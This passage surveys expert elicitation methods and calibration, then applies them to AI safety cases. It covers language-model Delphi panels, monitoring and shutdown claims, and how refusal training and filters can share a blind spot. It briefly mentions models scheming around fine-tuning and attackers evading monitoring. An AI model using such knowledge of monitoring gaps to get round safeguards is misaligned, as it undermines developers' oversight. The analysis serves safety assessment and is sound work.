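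In the example of the twelve nuclear assessors, if the three doubters had given way to the other nine, the panel's average failure probability would have fallen from about 0.08 to 0.01 without any new evidence. A group that followed SHELF carefully could avoid this by giving the doubters' view some weight in the agreed curve, but the facilitator would have to insist on it.

### Asking for the range first and the confidence afterwards

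The wording of a question can also affect calibration. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe research in which asking for the lower and upper bounds separately slightly reduced overconfidence, probably because people searched their memory twice.

The IDEA protocol uses a four-step question that goes further. It asks for the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best estimate, and then the expert's confidence that the truth lies inside the range. The organisers rescale each range to the same level of confidence, usually 80%:

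rescaled bound = best estimate + (stated bound − best estimate) × 80% / stated confidence

For example, an engineer might estimate that a review found 40% of the defects, and be 60% confident that the true figure is between 30% and 60%. The rescaled range is 27% to 67%.

This rule can fail for rare events. If an assessor's best estimate of a failure probability is 0.003, with 50% confidence in a range of 0.001 to 0.01, the rescaled lower bound is below zero. Hemming and colleagues cut such ranges off at the nearest possible value. Rescaling the logarithms would make more sense for failure probabilities.

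Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step question in three studies with a total of 79 experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine invertebrates. The experts' ranges should have contained the truth 80% of the time but did so 68% of the time. This was a substantial improvement on earlier studies, although the experts were still overconfident.

The benefit does not seem to come from giving the range before the best estimate. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, varied only this order in three online experiments with 550 members of the public and found no effect on calibration. In all nine comparisons, the best estimates were 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points closer to the truth when the range came first, but only one difference was statistically significant.

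Letting people choose their own confidence level probably matters more. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. So an organiser could get calibrated answers by asking for 70% ranges, but these would leave out the unlikely high values that contribute most to an average failure probability.

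Software developers' judgements were also significantly more accurate when someone else set the range. Developers are usually asked for a minimum and maximum amount of work that will include the actual amount with 90% probability. In *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty*, Jørgensen and Teigen (2002) instead asked them how likely the actual amount was to fall between, for example, 50% and 200% of their estimate. Jørgensen and Teigen think this helped partly because developers could use their records more easily, since they only had to recall how often past projects had stayed within those limits.

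This format suits reliability claims well. An assessor could state their confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Haran tested a related format in which people assign a probability to each of a set of intervals covering all possible values. It reduced overconfidence in Haran's experiments and sometimes eliminated it. For a protection system, the intervals could be the SIL bands, plus one for anything worse than SIL 1 and one for anything better than SIL 4.

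### Does calibration training carry over to engineering?

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment* (Goldenson and Stoddard, 2013) reports on training sessions for the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The 36 participants were mostly graduate students with industrial experience, along with a few of the institute's staff and members of a class on cost estimation in Australia. Each session lasted two and a half to three hours. Participants gave 90% ranges for a set of questions, saw the correct answers, discussed how to judge their uncertainty and then tried another set.

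Fourteen people answered four sets of general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Hoover Dam. Twenty-nine people answered three sets about real software projects, such as how many lines of code or years of work they involved. The table gives medians. Errors and widths are percentages of the true answer, and each error is measured from the middle of the range.

| | General knowledge, first set | General knowledge, last set | Software, first set | Software, last set |
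|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers inside the 90% ranges | 40% | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Error | 46% | 24% | 88% | 19% |
| Width of the range | 50% | 83% | 31% | 48% |

The strong software results may not be due to training alone, because from the second set of questions on, the participants also received details of each project and a table of similar projects. One participant worked out that projects produced roughly 3,000 to 4,500 lines of code per person per year, which was a very useful rule for the remaining questions.

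Most of the improvement probably came from this information. In the first set, a typical range extended only about 16% of the true value on either side of its midpoint, while the midpoint was typically off by 88%. If the ranges had been widened to their final width without improving the midpoints, few more of them would have contained the true value. A company might therefore get better estimates of what its reviews achieve by giving its engineers records of similar reviews than by training them in probability.

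A small comparison within the study suggests that some of the training carried over. Of 14 people who took the software questions in one group, seven had done the general-knowledge training the day before. Those seven gave ranges that contained the true answer more often in all three sets of questions, though the difference was statistically significant only in the second. Their ranges were also wider in all three sets, significantly in the first and third and marginally in the second. Their best estimates were no more accurate than the other seven's. They seem to have learned to admit more uncertainty, which is useful on any subject, but not how to estimate software better. One of the seven reported going back to "bad habits" in the first software set before widening the ranges again.

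The seven may also have been more motivated than the others, since everyone had volunteered. Even after training, the participants' 90% ranges contained the truth only 70% to 80% of the time. None of the questions concerned failures or defects, so the study can't show whether people who learn to give wider ranges for a program's size also do so for its failure probability.

### What forecasting contests add

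In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested much shorter training in a forecasting tournament, where people forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football. The more demanding version of the training took less than 30 minutes and modestly improved both calibration and accuracy. The students could learn from frequent results, whereas an assessor of a nuclear protection system might wait a whole career to see one.

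The reef study's results support choosing groups over individuals. After the discussion, six of the eight groups had more accurate best estimates than 75% of the individuals. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy, and no colleague had recommended the participants who proved most accurate and best calibrated.

Colleagues had also recommended more than twice as many men as women as experts, but the women's 80% ranges contained 81% of the true values and the men's 61%. Hemming and colleagues compared people on many characteristics, so one large difference could be partly luck. Still, recommendations gave an organiser little reason to expect better calibration. Selecting people by their forecasting record is more direct, and the superforecasters' results in the biology trial give this approach some support, though only on one subject.

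### A panel made of language models

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with a language model. Each panel has five members, all the same model, instructed to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer. The members give estimates and reasons, a mediator model summarises them anonymously, and the members answer again.

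Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels against known answers, using the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to predict it from the others. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both older models, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

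The predictions were also well calibrated, with average gaps of 1.6 to 4.1 points between predicted and actual success rates. But the panels answered only once in this test, so it provides no evidence about discussion. The members' own ranges contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated.

The full procedure, including discussion, has been compared only with human panels that were also estimating unknown quantities. In a study of malware development, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. In a study of ransomware, the model panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. For the number of criminal groups that would be active if they had a very capable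 AI model, the human panel's median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. For the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about half the human median. These comparisons measure agreement with human panels, which may have been wrong.

One ransomware question shows how discussion can spread an error. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The human experts took the question to be about the victims who pay. Four of the five Claude panel members started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. The fifth answered $575,000, learned from the mediator's summary that this was unusually high, and lowered it to $275,000, which brought the panel closer to agreement but removed its only good answer. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every member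 of both panels started within 6% of $550,000.

### Five personas are not five experts

The members of a model panel share one set of training data, so they are likely to know the same facts and repeat the same mistakes. On the ransomware questions, the choice of model affected the estimates much more than the choice of specialist persona. Estimates from different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.5 points after the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points, and by 4.4 after the summary.

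Averaging helps when people's errors partly cancel out. If n panel members are equally accurate and each pair's errors have the same correlation, their average is only as good as the average of a smaller number of independent experts:

equivalent number of independent experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If the errors of five panel members have a correlation of 0.9, the five count as about 1.1 independent members, and so would a hundred. Human panels have this problem too. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis that found correlations of at least 0.67 between experts in 93% of the studies tested, and at 0.67 five experts count as about 1.4. Small differences between the personas' estimates are a reason to expect little benefit from adding personas, though they don't prove that the errors have a correlation as high as 0.9.

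Using models from several companies should help, although companies train on much of the same public text. If many articles repeat that inspections find 57% of defects, every model may start from that figure rather than the 34% average that Wagner's survey found. Agreement between the models would then show only that the figure is widely published. An organiser could learn more by giving panels recent inspection records that were not in any model's training data and scoring their estimates against the defects that engineers found later.

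| Method | What researchers tested | Effect on calibration | Cost | Relevance to rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 16 comparisons with separate individuals and 8 with ordinary groups | Unclear, although Delphi usually did better | Typically three to four months for three rounds | Brings out reasons for doubt, but doubters may give way |
| IDEA | 58 people in eight groups, 13 outcomes | 80% ranges contained 77% of true values after discussion, up from 69% | Five weeks by email | Reveals different readings of a question and keeps individual answers |
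| SHELF | 3 specialists, 10 known answers | Possibly better than averaging, but with narrower ranges | Several hours together with a facilitator | One agreed curve can hide a minority's doubts |
| Four-step question | 79 experts in three studies | 80% ranges contained 68% of true values | One or two extra questions | Needs a logarithmic scale for very small probabilities |
| Judging a given range | Software developers' estimates of work | Significant improvement | Almost nothing | Suits claims that a failure probability is below a limit |
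| Calibration training | 36 people, general and software questions | 90% ranges contained 70% to 80% of true values, up from 10% to 40% | Up to three hours per session | Encourages wider ranges, but the questions did not cover failures |
| Short training with an app | 153 students forecasting football | Modest improvement | Under 30 minutes | Limited, because rare failures provide little feedback |
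| Scalable Delphi | 73 known success rates without discussion, and three human studies | Good for predicted rates, poor for the members' ranges | $11 to $76 and about 11 minutes to repeat the ransomware study | Cheap to repeat, but all members may miss the same cause |

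## Elicited percentages in AI safety cases

A safety case helps an AI developer use an expert panel's percentages to decide whether to release a model. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones that experts can judge, then combines their judgements. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Most percentages in a safety case express confidence in a claim, but some can state a gain, such as a developer's claim that a filter stops 90% of attacks. Nobody seems to have compared the final percentage of an AI safety case with what happened after release.

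### Seven percentages for one claim

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of a case about cyberattacks. Its broadest claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Part of the argument is that if a new kind of attack appeared, the developer would notice it and take the model offline within seven days. That depends on three smaller claims:

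- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the broad claim becoming false.

Each claim has evidence, such as a successful test of the shutdown procedure, and an assumption that makes the evidence relevant, such as that the test resembles a real emergency. The seventh item is the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues used invented probabilities to show the calculation.

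| | The claim is true, given the evidence | The assumption holds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Update | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shutdown | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay between steps | | 80% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 17%. This is correct if the items are independent, or if each estimate already assumes that the earlier items hold. Adding up the doubts gives a minimum instead. The seven doubts here add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. (Barrett and colleagues write that this method also assumes independence, but the minimum holds however the items are related.)

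For the whole claim to reach 95%, each of the seven items would need about 99.3%. Checking whether an assessor can be that sure is hardly practical, because 95% confidence would require 427 statements made at that level of certainty, all of them true.

Complete cases are much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) surveyed six published cases, which contained 110 pieces of evidence on average. If a claim needed 110 independent pieces of evidence and each was 99% certain, multiplying the probabilities would give 33% confidence in the claim.

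Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method is more useful for comparisons than for its final percentage. For example, attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, which casts doubt on the detection claim. If answering that doubt raised the detection estimate from 60% to 85%, the overall figure would rise from 17% to 25%. Answering a doubt about whether executives would shut the model down might raise that estimate from 80% to 90%, but the overall figure only to 20%. The team would therefore gain more by working on detection first, if the effort is similar. Errors in the other five percentages can't change this ranking, because they multiply both results equally.

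### Fifty copies of one model

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they built a Delphi panel from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. It worked as follows:

1. Fifty copies of the model received 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.
2. Each copy estimated the probability of an event.
3. The copies saw a summary of all the answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. They stopped early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points.
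4. A program averaged the answers, giving more weight to copies whose estimates had varied less between rounds.

The weighting rule is questionable, since a copy that kept repeating a wrong answer would count for more than one that corrected itself.

The panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes and posted after the model's training data ended. Unlike Lorenz and Fritz's test against known answers, this test scored the full procedure with feedback. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who had access to more recent news. But its probabilities were less extreme, so it may have been worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Panel members tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

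The panel then judged eight doubts about a published template for a cyber safety case. It gave a 19% chance to the doubt that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, and between 62% and 73% to each of the other seven. The standard deviations over ten runs were only 4 to 7 points, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that the answers are right.

The panel gave similar answers to seven quite different doubts, which suggests that it may not distinguish between them very well. Some of the doubts also can't be scored. For instance, "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has no date and no measure of what would count as outpacing. If the panel's figures were right, there would be at most a 27% chance that none of the eight doubts was justified, however the doubts were related. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove most of the doubts, so these figures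 don't describe a finished safety case.

### Networks, belief functions and opinions

Multiplication requires only one percentage per item. Other methods require more percentages, either to represent how the claims depend on one another or to separate ignorance from evidence against a claim.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims and their causes, with a probability for each claim under every combination of its causes. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use one to estimate whether a program that passes its tests is correct, allowing for a wrong specification and a faulty test oracle. With their invented probabilities, an incorrect program passes 33% of the time, and first checking that the specification is easy to test cuts this to 13%. This is useful for deciding what to improve. But the original network gives the program a 98.5% chance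 of being correct before testing, and a pass raises this only to 99.5%, so nearly all the final confidence comes from the starting assumptions.

Belief functions, from Dempster–Shafer theory, let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Someone looking at a distant traffic light might put 50% on red, 30% on "red or yellow" and 20% on "any colour". The belief in red is then 50%, but its plausibility is 100%, because none of the other belief rules red out. The theory is weakest at combining several sources. Researchers have proposed many rules for this, which can give different answers, and Bloomfield and Rushby think none suits the logical steps of a safety argument.

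Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply it to every part of an argument. For r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

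uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected probability is normally the belief plus half the uncertainty. After 18 successes and no failures, belief is 90%, uncertainty is 10% and the expected probability is 95%. After 189 successes and 9 failures, the expected probability is also 95%, but the uncertainty is only 1%, so a reader given only the 95% couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The advantage is smaller when there are no observations to count. An expert who simply states a belief and an uncertainty can be as badly calibrated as one who states a probability. Each link in the argument also needs two more opinions, one about the conclusion if the supporting claim is true and one if that claim is false.

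Diemert and Weber modelled the work involved for a case with about 350 parts and estimated 14 hours for a Bayesian network method, 26 for a belief-function method and 13 for Certus, their own method, which offers nine verbal levels from "reject" to "certain". Most of that time comes from their assumption that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes. A careful human panel would need far longer, and the comparison does not cover accuracy.

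### From 55% to 99.7% on the same evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby earlier proposed both calculations that Barrett and colleagues used, but they no longer recommend either for general use. They now choose a formula based on how the smaller claims support the larger one. In their example of three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the choice of formula greatly affects the result.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
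|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Subtract the total doubt from 100% | At least 55% |
| All are needed and they are independent | Multiply | 61% |
| All are needed, and the later ones are more likely if the earlier ones hold | Multiply 90%, 89% and 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Any one is enough, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
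| Any one is enough and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

A developer could therefore raise its confidence from 55% to 99.7% by describing the argument differently, without collecting new evidence. A reviewer should question that description as carefully as the percentages.

The weighted average is particularly easy to misuse. It gives the right probability if the system will face exactly one of the three hazards and the weights are the chances of each. If the system will face all three, every control has to work, and the chance of that is 61% if the controls are independent. The weighted average of 86.5% would then be the share of the risk that the controls cover.

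The last row has the weakness that Littlewood and Wright found in combining a test with a proof, since doubts with a shared cause can't simply be multiplied. Bloomfield and Rushby handle this by multiplying the result by the assessor's confidence that the evidence is diverse enough, but this can make the result too low. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, so together they give 99.5%. With 90% confidence in the diversity, the result falls to about 89.5%, lower than for testing alone. But even if the two overlapped completely, the testing would still justify 95%. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

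For the seven-day shutdown claim, Bloomfield and Rushby think multiplication is correct because each step assumes that the previous one succeeded. They get 22% instead of 17% because they leave out the assumption about delays.

### Implausible results and the replies

The best-known criticism of these methods is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report. It examined twelve methods and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. The other three had no suitable worked example to start from.

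In one method, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In methods that take averages, the result depends on how the claims are divided. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence for the twelve methods, only two of which had been assessed empirically. In one assessment, a method predicted 31 students' judgements about as well as the students reproduced their own, but the researchers had used the same data to set the method up. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after a presentation, that a method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study checked whether the claims in the arguments were true.

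Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after they have judged an argument logically sound. An argument with a hopeless hazard list would fail that review, and even without the review, their formula would give it less than 0.01% confidence. They call the splitting example contrived because ten small tests would each justify less confidence than one large test.

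This deals with gross defects better than with moderate ones. Suppose reviewers accept twenty claims, nineteen at 99% and one at 80%. The average is 98%, but if the conclusion needs all twenty and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the older calculations as an extra check for weak claims like the one at 80%. But their reply doesn't answer the main objection, because they don't compare any calculated confidence with outcomes either.

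### Leaving the numbers out

Many practitioners prefer to assess confidence qualitatively. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view and five had no clear opinion. At most two mentioned Bayesian networks as a way of gaining confidence, and at most two mentioned belief functions. Some doubted that a single number could represent a complicated judgement, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions about the inputs.

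The main qualitative alternative to elicited percentages is criticism by people who want to find a flaw. Barrett and colleagues describe how outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer thought they found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Such a discovery is more useful than a better estimate because engineers can fix the problem.

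Reviewers can also notice when an argument is missing, a problem that no formula for combining percentages would fix. Feakins and colleagues object that the template behind Barrett and colleagues' example supports its claim of no risk from new cyberattacks with evidence but no reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Verbal estimates also have problems. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Nobody can score a "fair chance" for accuracy afterwards, either. It therefore seems best for experts to state numbers that events can contradict, and for the people deciding on a release to treat any combined total as a reason to ask questions.

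### Four claims and three safeguards

Two calculations show how much the quality of the experts' estimates can matter. In the first, a release depends on four claims, and a panel is 95% confident in each. The second column of the table shows the result if only 70% of the claims that the panel calls 95% certain are true.

| Chance that all four claims are true | Claims hold 95% of the time | Claims hold 70% of the time |
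|---|---|---|
| If they are independent | 81% | 24% |
| Lowest possible under any dependence | 80% | 0% |
| Highest possible under any dependence | 95% | 70% |

If the panel is calibrated, the worst possible dependence lowers the result by only about one percentage point compared with independence, while poor calibration lowers it by 57 points. Miscalibration that severe is quite possible, since Goldenson and Stoddard's participants were still overconfident by 10 to 20 points after training.

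In the second calculation, which concerns stated gains, a developer has three safeguards against dangerous requests: training that makes the model refuse, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. Experts say that each stops 90% of attacks.

1. If the safeguards fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attacks get past all three. This is a 1,000-fold reduction.
2. Suppose instead that 2% of attacks defeat all three, perhaps because they use a disguise that none of the safeguards recognises.
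3. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it misses 8 in every 98 of the remaining attacks, or about 8.2%.
4. If the safeguards are independent for those attacks, 0.98 × 0.082 × 0.082 × 0.082, or about 0.0005, get through.
5. The total is 0.0205, which is a 49-fold reduction.

The experts' three estimates are exactly right in both cases, and testing each safeguard alone would confirm them. The mistake is multiplying the estimates when the safeguards share a blind spot. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot could never raise the reduction above 50-fold.

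Testing the safeguards together would reveal the problem with fairly few attacks. If 2% of attacks defeat all three, 150 representative attacks have a 96% chance of including at least one that gets through. If the reduction is 1,000-fold, that chance is 14%. Confirming the 1,000-fold figure would take about 3,000 attacks without a success.

Overstating the individual gains does similar damage. If each safeguard stopped only 70% of attacks, three independent safeguards would give a 37-fold reduction.

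### A procedure for using the percentages

Evidence from other fields suggests the following procedure. Researchers have tested some of its steps separately, mostly on other subjects, but nobody has tested the full procedure.

1. Define the event. "Unacceptable cyber risk" could become "more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack causing over $1 billion of damage within a year". The definition should also name the versions of the model and its safeguards. There is good evidence that this matters, because both human and model panels have made large errors by misreading a question.
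2. Record every estimate, with reasons, before the results arrive. The biology trial showed that this is feasible and can expose large mistakes. Whether it makes the estimates themselves any better is unknown.
3. Score the panel on seed questions. Dozens of studies support this as a way to find out who gives reliable ranges, but none of them covered assurance techniques or AI safeguards.
4. Show the spread of answers as well as the average. An average would hide a split like the one on the nuclear panel. Decision-makers should also see the chance that a claim is false, since Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that patients accept more risk when they hear "90% have no side effects" than when they hear about the other 10%.
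5. Model common causes and test the safeguards together. The experiment with 27 versions of one program gives strong evidence that independence can fail. The size of the overlap between AI safeguards is still a matter of judgement until someone measures it.
6. Apply a margin for causes that nobody listed. The available ratios come from rockets and reactors, so using them for AI is only a proposal.
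7. Test whether the decision survives if the estimates are wrong. This is ordinary good practice in risk analysis, but its benefit for AI release decisions is untested.

For an AI panel, the most useful seed questions would be about test results due within weeks. The panel could predict how many of 500 harmful requests a new model will answer in an outside test, what share of a set of hacking tasks an agent will complete, or how many hours testers will need to get past a new filter. These questions are also much closer to the panel's subject than Metaculus questions about world events.

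Even twenty unrelated seed questions can distinguish a panel whose confidence in claims is well calibrated from one that is badly overconfident. Suppose the organisers trust a panel only if at least 18 of 20 claims it called 95% certain prove true. A calibrated panel would pass 92% of the time, and a panel whose claims prove true 70% of the time would pass only 4% of the time. The test is much worse at detecting small errors, since a panel that is right 90% of the time would pass about two times in three.

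If a panel is made of language models, the answers to its questions must also be absent from the models' training data and unavailable to them through search. Some of the questions should be about safeguards, not just model abilities, because a good score on one kind of question may not carry over to another. No set of questions with quick answers can show that a panel is calibrated about rare disasters.

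### Finding the point where the decision changes

Suppose the chance of a serious attack in a year is 10% without safeguards, and the developer will accept no more than 1 in 1,000. If the risk falls in proportion to the attacks stopped, a 1,000-fold reduction brings it to 1 in 10,000. Applying a fivefold margin raises that to 1 in 2,000, which is still acceptable. But with the shared blind spot, which the calculation left out, the risk is about 1 in 490, or twice the limit, so the fivefold margin would not have been enough.

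Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for including the chance that an argument is wrong:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong

The worst-case bound for nuclear protection systems uses the same formula, with the second risk set to certain failure. In this safety case, the argument is that the safeguards fail independently. If the only way it could be wrong is the 2% blind spot, the developer needs 54% confidence in independence to stay within its risk limit. If being wrong means that any attack that defeats one safeguard defeats them all, the risk in that case is 1 in 100, and the developer needs 91% confidence.

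A panel might say that it is 95% confident, which is enough in both cases. If its scores on seed questions suggest that such claims hold only 70% of the time, its confidence is enough in the first case but not the second. The developer could then delay the release until it had tested the safeguards together to find out how often one attack defeats several of them.

### When attackers adapt or the model changes

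Calculations like these treat the share of successful attacks as fixed, but attackers look for whatever works and then repeat it. If people shared the disguise that defeats all three safeguards, it might account for 20% of attacks instead of 2%. The reduction would then fall from 49-fold to about 5-fold, and each safeguard alone would stop only about 73% of attacks, even though the model and its safeguards had not changed. The panel should therefore state what it assumes attackers know and how long they have to try, and it should estimate again when a new method becomes public.

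Barrett and colleagues identify a harder version of this problem. Developers can't test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. But an assessor can't be very confident that monitoring will detect an unknown kind of attack, especially when attackers are trying to hide it. Barrett and colleagues suggest paying more attention to resilience, which means limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

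Developers could also update their confidence as evidence arrives. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation of a car's traffic-cone detector. The detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%) in earlier tests. During simulated driving, confidence in it rises gradually while it stays within its permitted error rate and drops immediately when it exceeds that rate.

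The rule deliberately reacts more sharply to violations than standard probability theory would, so its output is probably better used as an alarm than as a calibrated probability. It would also need changes to handle attackers, who, unlike cones, can deliberately evade detection. A month without detected misuse could mean either that the safeguards are working or that attackers have learned to avoid the monitoring. A rule that raised confidence in both cases would make the developer more confident as more misuse went undetected.

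Replacing the model can invalidate estimates even faster. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for focusing on release, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system. A claim such as "the model can't help with this attack" may become false as soon as the model is replaced, while a claim about how quickly staff can shut a model down may still hold. If the safety case records which claims depend on the model, the developer can send those back to the panel and keep the rest.

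The same applies to a panel that runs on a language model. When the provider replaces that model, the old seed scores don't apply to the new panel. The organisers need to score the new model on fresh questions, because its training data may include the answers to the old ones.
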